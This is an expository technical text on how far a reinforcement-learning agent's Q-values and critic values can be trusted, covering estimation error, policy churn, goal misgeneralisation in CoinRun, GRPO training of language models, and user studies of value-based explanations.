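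Q-values are sometimes larger than any return the agent could get, so they must be wrong. Chau (2021), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping*, trained a simulated robot to push six objects into the right areas of a table. Each object earns 2 and finishing earns 10, so no return can exceed 22. With γ = 0.99, the network's Q-values were between 50 and 55, and only 19% of its pushes moved anything. Noise was one cause, and another was that the network calculated values on a coarse grid of positions and interpolated between them, so no position between grid points could have the highest value. To give a good push between grid points its correct value, the network usually had to overrate a neighbouring grid point. Comparing Q-values with the largest possible return is a quick way to find such errors without test runs.

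Q-values can accurately forecast an agent's return even when the agent plays badly. Montezuma's Revenge is the one game where Double DQN didn't overestimate, and Nagarajan and colleagues report that their agents earned no reward there. An estimate of 0 is accurate for a policy that earns 0, but it is much too low as an estimate of Q*, since a human tester scores over 4,000 points.

### Why a small Bellman error is weak evidence

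Test runs are still needed even when the Q-values agree closely with each other. The Bellman error measures how far they disagree, as the difference between an estimate and its target, averaged over the chance events in the environment. If it is zero for every action in every state, and rewards are discounted, the Q-values equal Q*. But a small error doesn't mean that they are nearly right.

Suppose a task never ends and every Q-value is 50 too high. If γ = 0.99, each target is too high by 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. The Bellman error, which is the difference between a Q-value and its target, is then only 0.5. In general, a Bellman error of at most d everywhere guarantees only that the Q-values are within d/(1 − γ) of Q*, which is 100d when γ = 0.99.

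The guarantee also requires the Bellman error to be small in every state, but an inspector can check only a sample. If the value of a state just outside the sample is wrong, the values leading up to it can be wrong by a matching amount without any Bellman error in the sample. If the warehouse robot's estimates are 50 instead of 10 for loading the van and 45 instead of 9 for driving to the bay, the drive has no Bellman error. The mistake shows up only when someone checks the loading step, where the reward is 10.

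A large Bellman error is more informative, since it proves that some estimate is wrong.

### When the order survives

A greedy agent's choice depends only on the differences between its Q-values in the current state. The robot's correct values at the junction are 9 for the drive and 6 for the near box. If both estimates are 50 too high, the robot still drives. If only the estimate for the near box is 4 too high, the robot picks the box and loses 3 in expected return.

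An error that is harmless in one state can still cause a wrong choice in another. Suppose both estimates at the bay are 4 too low, 6 for the van and −2 for the floor. At the bay, the robot still loads the van. But the target for the drive is now 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is less than the alternative's value of 6, so after enough updates the robot stops going to the bay. Overestimation can harm a policy in the same way. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimating every value by the same amount would not change the choices, but in practice the excess varies between states, and bootstrapping turns that variation into wrong comparisons between actions.

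If we have a limit on the errors, we can say exactly when the order is safe. Let every estimate in a state be within e of Q*, and suppose the learned value of action a is more than 2e above that of action b. Then

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q̂(s, a) − e > Q̂(s, b) + e ≥ Q*(s, b)

so a really is better. A learned gap above 2e settles the order, and a smaller one does not.

The same reasoning limits the cost of a wrong choice. Let a be the action with the highest learned value and a* the one that is really best. The value loss is

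Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, a) ≤ [Q̂(s, a*) + e] − [Q̂(s, a) − e] ≤ 2e

because Q̂(s, a*) can't be higher than Q̂(s, a). If the chosen action leads the runner-up by g, the loss is at most 2e − g, or zero if g is larger than 2e.

Over a whole run, the losses from each choice add up as in the previous section, with later ones discounted. If the limit e holds in every state, the total is at most 2e(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses at most 0.2 from a single choice but up to 20 over a run. Most agents will lose far less than 20, because that figure assumes the worst possible mistake at every step. Still, when γ is close to 1, small errors in Q-values don't guarantee a good policy.

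On the cliff grid, the Q-value for going right from the sixth edge cell is 2 higher than that of the next-best action, so their order is correct as long as every error is below 1. In Noel's game of Blotto, the Q-value of the even split 4-3-3 is 0.24 higher than that of 5-5-0, so errors must be below 0.12 to guarantee the order. The noise from the constant step size alone was larger than that limit.

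Since an error shared by every action doesn't change their order, e only has to cover the error that remains after we subtract the same constant from every estimate in the state. The order can therefore be right even when the values are impossible, as some were in Racetrack, but it would be unwise to count on this. If each estimate is wrong by about 1,400 and the errors differ between actions by 1%, they can reverse any gap smaller than 14. An impossible value proves that at least one error is large, but we can't tell from the Q-values alone how much of that error the other actions share.

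The main difficulty with the rule is finding e. The rule requires the largest error for any action, but comparing Q-values with returns gives only the average error for chosen actions. In practice, we can start with a given gap and work out how accurate the Q-values would have to be for it to reflect a real difference between the actions.

### Small gaps

In many tasks, Q-values have to be very accurate to rank actions correctly, because one action out of thousands rarely changes the return much. Suppose an agent expects a return of 20 with γ = 0.99, and the second-best action is a wrong move that it can undo on the next step. The reward then arrives two steps later, which reduces the return to 20 × 0.99² = 19.6. The gap is 0.4, so we can be sure of the order only if the error in each Q-value is below 0.2, or 1% of the value. The gaps are even smaller when an agent makes decisions more often,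 because each decision matters less.

When the action gap is small, an agent is more likely to choose the wrong action but loses less when it does. It can lose value in a state only if the true action gap there is at most 2e, and then it loses at most 2e. The average loss per decision is no more than 2e times the share of states with such small gaps. If that share is proportional to e, halving e cuts this limit to a quarter. Amir-massoud Farahmand analysed this effect in 2011, and it helps to explain why agents with poor value estimates often play well. An agent loses nothing in states where two actions are exactly tied, since either choice is correct.

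Some algorithms deliberately widen the gaps between Q-values. Advantage Learning lowers each action's target by a fraction of the gap between its value and the best action's value. With a fraction of 0.9, every gap is ten times as large once a table of Q-values has converged, but the best action stays the same. This makes the order more robust, but a gap of 4 then means a loss of only 0.4. An inspector therefore needs to know which algorithm produced the Q-values before reading a gap as a loss.

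### Policy churn

Small gaps between Q-values also make the greedy action unstable during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often it changes. They took states from the agent's memory of past play and calculated the share in which the current network and a copy one learning update older had different greedy actions.

Over 15 Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in an average of about 9% of states for a Double DQN agent and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a different design. Each Double DQN update uses only 32 remembered steps. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. Over the 10 million updates of a full training run, the greedy action in an average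 state changes about a million times.

Churn continues after learning has levelled off. In Pong, where the agent's play was arguably optimal, the highest-valued action still changed in about 5% of states with every update. Many of these changes must be harmless. While the ball is moving away, for example, it may make no difference which way the paddle goes. But most switches were between actions with different effects, and giving agents the full set of 18 actions, many of them redundant, hardly affected the rate, so redundant actions aren't the main explanation.

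Schaul and colleagues tested other causes by continuing to train a good agent under altered conditions. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data the agent learned from. It also stayed high when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with returns from actual play, which rules out bootstrapping as the main cause. It dropped sharply when they trained only a linear function instead of the deep network. Advantage Learning reduced it too, as we would expect if small gaps contribute. They propose that churn needs both a noisy learning process and a network in which every update can shift the values of all states.

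Researchers disagree about whether churn is a fault. Schaul and colleagues argue that it helps agents explore by making them try different near-best actions. In their experiments, Double DQN often learned well without deliberate random moves after the first 2% of training, but its performance collapsed in most games when they also removed churn from its behaviour.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, argue that churn is harmful because unintended changes in values and in the policy feed each other through later updates. Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of stored states at each update and penalises the squared difference between the network's current Q-values for those states and its Q-values one update earlier. Adding this penalty to Double DQN reduced churn and raised scores in MinAtar, a set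 of simplified Atari games. They also found churn in PPO, TD3 and SAC, three widely used agents with a separate actor.

The two positions can be reconciled if an agent needs some churn, but much less than it normally has. Schaul and colleagues also had the agent act with a copy of the network that they refreshed only occasionally. Refreshing it about every 1,000 updates preserved most of churn's benefit for exploration.

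Tang and Berseth mention another remedy, from Kapturowski and colleagues (2023), which adds a separate output to the network and trains it to imitate the ε-greedy policy. Anyone inspecting such an agent would have to read that output as well as the Q-values. Neither remedy makes the Q-values more accurate by itself, because a penalty on change also preserves a wrong ranking.

A saved network captures a policy that was still changing when training stopped. If the designer had saved it one update later, the greedy action might have been different in one state out of ten or twenty. A practical precaution is to save a few dozen copies over the last stretch of training and count how often each action has the highest Q-value in the states of interest. An action that ranks first in every copy is part of what the agent has learned. If the top action keeps changing, the inspector shouldn't base an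 explanation of the agent's strategy on the one that ranked first in the final copy.

### Values that no available policy can earn

Another kind of error would remain even with unlimited data and no noise. Q-learning calculates each target as if the agent could pick the best action separately in every state. A table allows that, but a neural network of limited size may be unable to represent every combination of choices. Tyler Lu, Dale Schuurmans and Craig Boutilier called the resulting error delusional bias in 2018.

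Suppose the warehouse robot has two buttons. At the junction, A drives to the bay and B drops the parcel in the near box. At the bay, A leaves the parcel on the floor and B loads it onto the van. The robot's network is too simple to rank the buttons differently in the two places, although it can give each place a different overall value. Its greedy policy must therefore be to always press A, which leaves the parcel on the floor and earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, or to always press B, which drops the parcel in the near box and earns 6.

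Now the robot practises at the bay and correctly learns Q-values of 10 for B and 2 for A. When it next trains at the junction, the target for A is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 6 for B. But the robot can only get 9 by choosing A at the junction and B at the bay, and the network can't represent that combination. If most of the training data come from the junction, the updates push the shared ranking towards A. The robot then drives to the bay and leaves the parcel on the floor, for a return of 1.8 instead of 6.

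Both targets in this example are correct values of Q*, but they don't belong to any policy the robot could follow. Double Q-learning doesn't help, because a second set of estimates would contain the same 9.

Lu and colleagues proposed recording which choices each value depends on, and combining values only when a single available policy could make all of those choices. Keeping these records takes a lot of computation in large problems. It isn't clear how much delusional bias matters for today's networks, which can represent far more combinations of choices than this robot's. Comparing the estimate with actual returns can reveal a problem, since the robot collects 1.8 where the estimate may be close to 9, but the gap would look like ordinary overestimation.

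### Several networks instead of one

One way to estimate e is to see how much Q-values vary between networks that should agree. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task. If their errors are independent, averaging K of them divides the standard deviation of the error by √K, so ten networks reduce it by a factor of about 3.2. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

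σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

where σ² is the variance of one network's error. With ρ = 0.5, ten networks reduce the standard deviation by only 26%, and no number of networks can reduce it by more than 29%. The disagreement between them also understates the error, because it contains only the part they don't share.

How much they share depends on where the networks come from:

| Networks compared | Variation they can reveal | Errors they are likely to share |
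|---|---|---|
| Copies saved late in one run | churn and recent noise | anything the run never explored or corrected |
| Several outputs on one network | noise in the separate layers | errors in the shared layers |
| Runs with different random seeds | luck in the starting weights and in exploration | errors due to the algorithm, the network design or the training environment |

Nagarajan and colleagues found more overestimation when two sets of Q-values shared layers than when they came from two separate networks, so the second row matters in practice.

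Repeated seeds are the most informative of the three, but they require the most compute. They can show whether a strategy results from the task or from chance in one run. In Racetrack, for example, two networks that differed only in their seed headed for different goals. Averaging their Q-values would be a mistake because the result would not describe how either network drives. Averaging works better for copies of a network saved near the end of one run, because their policies are usually similar.

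Agreement between seeds can't rule out an error they all share. If Chau had trained ten networks with the same interpolation, all ten would have favoured the same grid points. Ten DQNs would all tend to overestimate, so the average of their Q-values would still be too high. To detect such errors, the inspector needs a comparison from outside the group, such as actual returns, an exact solution of a small version of the task, or an agent trained with a different algorithm.

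An ensemble also can't replace the network being inspected. Suppose nine networks give the drive the higher Q-value and the deployed one gives it to the near box. The nine are evidence that the drive is better, but the deployed robot will still use the box.

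## When values and behaviour come apart

So far, the agent has mostly been in states like those it trained on, and it has usually taken the action with the highest Q-value. In practice, an agent may meet states unlike any from training, or a separate part of the program may choose its actions. Even if the Q-values are accurate and the agent acts on them, they aren't enough to establish what it is trying to achieve.

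### Unfamiliar states in Amidar

As on the Racetrack maps, a network outputs Q-values even for states that were not in its training data. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested how reliable these values are. They trained a DQN, with a double Q-learning target and other standard improvements, on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid, earns a reward the first time it covers each line segment, and loses if it touches one of five enemies.

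They divided the states of the game into three groups:

- On-policy states are those the trained agent reaches when it plays from the normal start.
- Off-policy states are those the agent doesn't reach, although a different way of playing would.
- Unreachable states are valid positions that no sequence of moves from the normal start leads to.

To produce off-policy states, they gave the agent control of games already 100 to 900 steps in. Up to that point, either a person or a differently trained agent had played, or the agent itself had played and then made 10 or 20 random moves. For unreachable states, they built their own version of Amidar and changed one thing before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved an enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, marked one to four segments as already covered, or put the player in a random place.

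In the normal game, the errors in the agent's value estimates were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. In the other two groups, the agent always overestimated. Its scores also dropped, most of all when some segments were already covered or the player started in a random place. In those games the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single segment. In one example, marking one segment as covered cut the reward by a factor of about ten, although it put the player slightly closer to finishing the level.

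The altered games could have been harder, so Witty and colleagues also trained a new agent on each kind of alteration. Four of these five agents earned between 74% and 94% of the original agent's normal reward, which suggests those games were not much harder. The fifth, trained with enemies missing, earned only 14%. Removing enemies is very unlikely to make the game harder, so something probably went wrong in that training run.

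Witty and colleagues found that the value error was largest where the reward was lowest, and took this as a sign that choosing well is related to estimating well. But the error is the estimate minus the return, so if the estimate stays the same, the error grows as the return falls. Suppose an agent expects 10 and collects 9, for an error of 1. If it still expects 10 in an altered game but collects 2, the error is 8. Their chart also divides each error by the reward collected, which would turn these errors into 0.11 and 4, making the second 36 times the first instead of 8 times. The results are therefore compatible with value estimates that hardly change when the game is altered.

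*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) later found values of this kind in a driving task at a roundabout. The Q-values were similar for familiar states and for new combinations of familiar elements. The algorithm was conservative Q-learning, which is designed to keep the values of untried actions low, but this evidently doesn't protect against unfamiliar states.

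An ordinary-looking Q-value is therefore no evidence that the agent has encountered anything like the current state. The state's distance from the training data in the network's last hidden layer is a better warning sign. Witty and colleagues found that this distance was large in the unreachable states where the agent did worst. An inspector could calculate it for the doubtful patches on the Racetrack maps if the training states were still available.

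Other researchers have since found similar drops in score in games besides Amidar. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested several kinds of agent, including DQNs, on altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes made the game easier, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. People who had practised the original games improved on 13 of the 15 altered games they tried. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. In Pong, agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and they played worse when the paddle stopped following the ball. The study confirms that agents play badly in unfamiliar states, but it doesn't show whether they also overestimate the value of their actions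 there, because Blüml and colleagues measured only scores and not value estimates.

More varied training helps. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random moves, the agent's reward nearly doubled in games that a person had started and in the unreachable states. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Explore-Go*. They trained agents to reach the centre of a small grid from four starting points, each with its own background colour. On the shortest routes, each colour always had the same best move, so an agent could learn to choose its move by colour. An agent that explored first saw every colour with every best move, and it did much better with new colours.

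By contrast, the roundabout paper argues that no amount of exploration or extra data will fix the value estimates for unseen combinations. Both claims could be true. Weltevrede and colleagues measured how well the agents played, and an agent can choose correctly even when its value estimates are inaccurate.

### Actor and critic in CoinRun

A greedy DQN's Q-values show what it will do next, even in an unfamiliar state, because it takes the action with the highest Q-value, whereas an actor-critic agent's values may not show its next action.

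In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training, but it was in a random place in the tests.

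The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them for a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that moves and jumps to the right at random.

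Langosco and colleagues used PPO, whose critic estimates only the values of states. They averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was aiming to reach it, as these values might suggest. In a typical run, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent seeking the highest value would have stopped there or come back. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

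The two parts of the agent can disagree because the critic affects the actor only during training, through an estimate of each action's advantage. In its simplest form, this is

Â(s, a) = r + γ · V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where V̂ is the critic's estimate of a state's value. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose V̂ is 8 just before the wall and 5 beyond it. With γ = 0.99, going through the wall has an advantage of 0.99 × 5 − 8 = −3.05, so training on that step would discourage it. But the agent could never pass the wall in training, so the actor never received this correction. Moving right and heading for the wall led to the same actions there, and the actor and the critic could each learn a different one.

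Someone relying on the critic would have correctly concluded that the coin didn't matter to the agent, but would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. The high value at the wall may even have been accurate in training, where an agent that reached the wall was always about to collect the coin. A high value means the critic predicts that reward will follow, but it doesn't mean the actor is aiming for that state.

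A critic can also be misleading about familiar states. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) describes agents that learned to balance a pole under two strengths of gravity, with the same kind of observations in both. Critics with a separate output for each gravity learned a higher starting value for weak gravity than for strong gravity. A critic with a single output learned a value in between, which was too low for weak gravity and too high for strong gravity.

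An actor can still learn from an inaccurate critic. If the algorithm only subtracts the critic's estimate from the return the agent collected, an error in the estimate makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average.

### Language models without a critic

Many language models now learn by reinforcement learning without a critic. The model writes an answer and receives a reward, for instance if it solves a maths problem correctly. Each token, a word or part of a word, counts as an action. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) needs a critic, which is often as large as the model itself according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, avoids the extra memory and computation by comparing answers with each other.

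For each question, GRPO has the model write a group of answers. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes how GRPO typically applies the same advantage to every token in an answer. If the correct answer includes a mistake that the model later corrected, training encourages the mistake too.

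GRPO never estimates what would have followed a different token, so there are no Q-values to inspect after training. The model gives each possible next token a probability, but this measures how often it would choose the token, not how much reward would follow. To get a Q-value, an inspector would have to add the token, let the model finish the answer many times and average the rewards.

Dropping the critic saves memory and also removes what *Learning Without Critics* (2025) calls a known source of instability and bias. But critics are still in use. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used a small batch of data, and GRPO often caught up or overtook it with larger batches. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed even larger batches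 to catch up, so critics may become more common as developers train models for such work. Even then, PPO's critic would give only state values, not Q-values, and developers can discard it after training because the model runs without it.

### One policy, many rewards

Suppose an agent's Q-values are exact and it always takes the best action. We still can't tell from its choices which reward it learned from. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can add a bonus to every step without changing which policy is optimal, provided the bonus has the form

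γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the potential, can be any function that assigns a number to each state, as long as it assigns 0 to the end of a run. Designers use this technique, called potential-based shaping, to guide an agent toward a distant reward.

Take the warehouse robot with γ = 0.9, and set the potential to 5 at the junction and 10 at the bay. Driving to the bay originally earned 0 and now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. Loading the van earned 10 and now earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The full results are:

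| State and action | Original reward | Original Q* | New reward | New Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction: use the near box | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Junction: drive to the bay | 0 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Bay: load the van | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bay: leave on the floor | 2 | 2 | −8 | −8 |

Both Q-values at the junction fall by 5 and both at the bay fall by 10, so the action gaps are still 3 and 8 and the robot makes the same choices. But the robot's goal seems to be loading vans under the original reward and reaching the bay under the new one, where loading the van only avoids a penalty.

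The shift is the same for every action because the potentials cancel out along the way. The agent gains the potential of each state on entering it and loses it again on leaving, and only the potential of the first state remains. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general rule:

Q_new(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

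Other rewards fit the same policy. We could double every reward, or change the reward for leaving the parcel on the floor to any number below 10, and the best actions would stay the same.

Exact Q-values contain more information than choices do. An inspector who also knows γ and where each action leads can use the Bellman equation to calculate the rewards. With the new values, the reward for driving to the bay must be 4 − 0.9 × 0 = 4. Skalse and colleagues prove that this method recovers the average reward of every action.

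Learned Q-values are rarely exact, and an error shared by every action in a state looks just like shaping. Suppose the robot learned from the original reward and its estimates at the junction are right, but both of its estimates at the bay are 10 too low. The inspector would calculate a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 0 = 9 for driving to the bay, although the true reward is 0. Such errors don't change the action gaps, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that differences between Q-values cannot rule out any shaped version of the reward.

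The initial Q-values can have the same effect. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose Q-values start at the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping bonus. Two robots could therefore behave identically throughout training while having different Q-values in every state.

Exact Q-values also don't determine how the reward depends on an action's outcome. Suppose the robot puts parcels on a conveyor that sends half to depot A and half to depot B. The Q-value is 5 whether the reward is 10 for A and 0 for B, 0 for A and 10 for B, or 5 for each. If the conveyor sends everything to A in deployment, the true values in these three cases are 10, 0 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcomes have different probabilities in deployment than in training, rewards that fit the training Q-values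 can give that action any average reward in deployment. The result applies only when rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action.

### Narrowing down the goal

These results are less of a problem for someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, so an inspector doesn't need to know which shaped version of a reward an optimal agent learned from. The inspector still has to work out which goal the agent learned when two goals agree in training but conflict later, such as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level.

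The designer usually knows the training reward, which rules out any goal that would have led to poor results in training. In CoinRun, however, several goals remained possible, even though only the coin gave a reward. Langosco and colleagues found a similar problem in a maze where agents used keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys always helped. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Accurate Q-values from training would have been high for picking up a key, but they could not have shown whether the agent would still seek keys it had no use for.

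Varying the environment eliminates more candidate goals. Making the wall permeable ruled out the wall as the actor's goal. Goal misgeneralisation also became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that in grid worlds, training on randomly varied levels still produced goal misgeneralisation. Choosing levels by the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, was more reliable but not perfect.

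Tests of an agent settle only how it behaves in the situations they cover. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers observers who see an agent in one environment and want to predict its decisions in another. They can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better under every internal model the agent could have, given what they have seen. If we have watched a CoinRun agent only in training levels, and we then put it in a level with the coin behind it and the end ahead, we can't rule out that it will go back for the coin or that it will go on to the end.

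Some of the remaining goals are much more plausible than others, and giving each a prior probability takes this into account. Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small maze, comparing how well an agent's path fitted the pursuit of some goal with how well it fitted a policy with no goal. An agent that headed for the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that got stuck. They acknowledge that a useful prior is hard to define for larger problems and that the calculation soon becomes intractable.

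If only two candidate rewards are left, a person can choose between them by answering one question. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary method to derive two possible rewards for CoinRun from training rewards and unlabelled images of the new levels. One reward was for getting the coin and the other for reaching the right-hand end. A person then saw a picture of success under each reward and chose one. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without asking anyone, reached 65.42%. In CoinRun the researchers already knew which two goals to look for, but in a new task the right one might not be among the candidates.

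## Whether seeing Q-values helps people judge an agent

The person who chose between two possible rewards for CoinRun only had to compare two pictures. Other researchers show people an agent's Q-values, usually as bar charts or coloured maps, and test whether this helps them understand the agent. Most participants have no training in AI. The results are hard to compare because "understanding" means different things in different studies.

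### Satisfaction, prediction and judgement

The studies often mix three outcomes:

- Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation, or how far they say they trust the agent after seeing it.
- Prediction is whether they can say what the agent will do next.
- Judgement is whether they can tell a good agent from a bad one, or a good choice from a mistake.

People can predict an agent's choice from its Q-values, and be satisfied with an explanation of it, without being able to judge whether the choice was rational. The warehouse robot's Q-values were 6 for the near box and 5.6 for the drive, so anyone who saw them could have predicted that it would use the box. They might also have been satisfied with the true explanation that the robot preferred the box because the box had the higher estimate. But the choice lost 3 points of return, which the display would not have shown.

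In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too heavily on ratings and should test what people can do with an explanation. They suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, its overall goal or its next sub-goal, or to say what change in the situation would alter its choice. In one of their examples, people learn to predict a soldier's moves in a small grid world from a display of its Q-values. These tests improve on ratings, but they all compare a person's answer with what the agent does or is trying to do, so a person could get a perfect score even when the agent plays terribly.

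### Predicting the next move

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people with no AI background on a simplified strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted its target and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw reward bars, which split each action's Q-value by type of reward. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the Q-values, and a fourth saw both.

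No group became better at predicting over the 14 decisions, and no display was best throughout. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanation predicted correctly. At three others, people who saw both displays did worst and those who saw neither did best, apparently because people with both displays tried to take too much into account. When the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than guessing.

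*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compared raw Q-values with other explanations. The 81 participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square, past coloured shapes that might be dangerous. The researchers set up the first round so that everyone predicted wrongly. Participants then saw the right answer, along with an explanation in most groups, and made predictions on two more maps.

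The Q-value group saw the average value along each route, for example 9.85 for going up and 9.69 for going down. Another group saw a heat map of the agent's values. The "experiential" explanation was a sentence saying that one route passed near the dangerous blue obstacles. To produce it, the program used extra networks that learn how strongly each source of reward affects each part of the map. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of people:

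| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Comments described it as useful | Understandability, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 (86%) | 81% | 4.38 |
| Q-values | 14 of 21 (67%) | 48% | 3.28 |
| Heat map | 12 of 19 (63%) | 32% | 3.00 |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) | – | – |

People found the experiential explanations significantly more useful and easier to understand than Q-values or heat maps. For predictions, only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. Q-values may have improved predictions a little, but the study was far too small to tell. If the true rates were 67% and 55%, a study would need about 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

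The task was also unfavourable to Q-values. To predict the agent's route on a new map, participants had to know which shapes were dangerous, and two averages from the previous map don't contain that information. If they had seen the Q-values for the new map before answering, they could have picked the higher one. So the study shows that Q-values are a poor way to teach people about an agent's surroundings, but it doesn't test how well people can interpret Q-values in the situation those values describe.

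Scoring predictions as right or wrong also treats every wrong answer alike. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes a finer measure for a board game, the difference between the agent's value for its best move and its value for the move the person predicted. At one point the agent valued its best two squares at 0.2118 and 0.2009, so predicting the second-best square would be an error of 0.011. At another, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, and the same mistake would be an error of 0.043. This is a sensible measure of prediction but would be a bad measure of judgement, because it relies on the agent's own estimates and so gives a worse score to a person who spots a better move than the agent's.

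### Recognising what an agent prefers

People seem to learn more from reward bars when the question is about an agent's preferences. Anderson and colleagues asked participants at the end of their sessions to describe how the agent made decisions, and scored the answers. Those who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086). Among the four groups, the reported advantage over no explanation was for people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps.

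The marking may have favoured participants who saw the reward bars. A quarter of the marks were for saying that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the researchers introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this aim, 36 had seen the bars.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained driving and Pac-Man agents with different reward weights. They asked people which of two rewards each agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people took part in the driving study and 159 in the Pac-Man study. Some saw videos, while others saw still images with reward bars. The program selected the scenes either at random or by the importance of the state.

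Reward bars improved the answers in both studies. One comparison was especially hard because the agent had earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With bars, 55% of answers were correct for important scenes and 44% for random ones. With videos alone, 26% and 18% were correct, both below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

The driving result is convincing because the correct answers came from the reward weights. In the Pac-Man study, the researchers decided what each agent preferred by watching it play and looking at its Q-values. Participants with reward bars therefore saw some of the evidence the researchers had used to determine the correct answers, which makes the larger effect in that study less impressive.

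Knowing what an agent prefers can help someone judge it if they also know what the designer wanted. For example, a driving agent that mainly prefers speed is a bad choice for a designer who wanted it to keep to the right-hand lane. But the participants didn't have to decide whether any agent was good at getting what it preferred or had the right preferences.

### Satisfaction and trust

People's ratings of an explanation don't reliably show how much they have learned from it. The reward bars in the study by Septon and colleagues improved people's answers without making them more satisfied or confident than the videos did. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about a team of agents, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. Conversely, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that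 people were satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information, and that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test scores.

Researchers still use ratings as evidence of trust. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated how strongly they agreed that they could anticipate the agents' next moves, and the average rating was 4.00. A person can agree but predict the moves wrongly.

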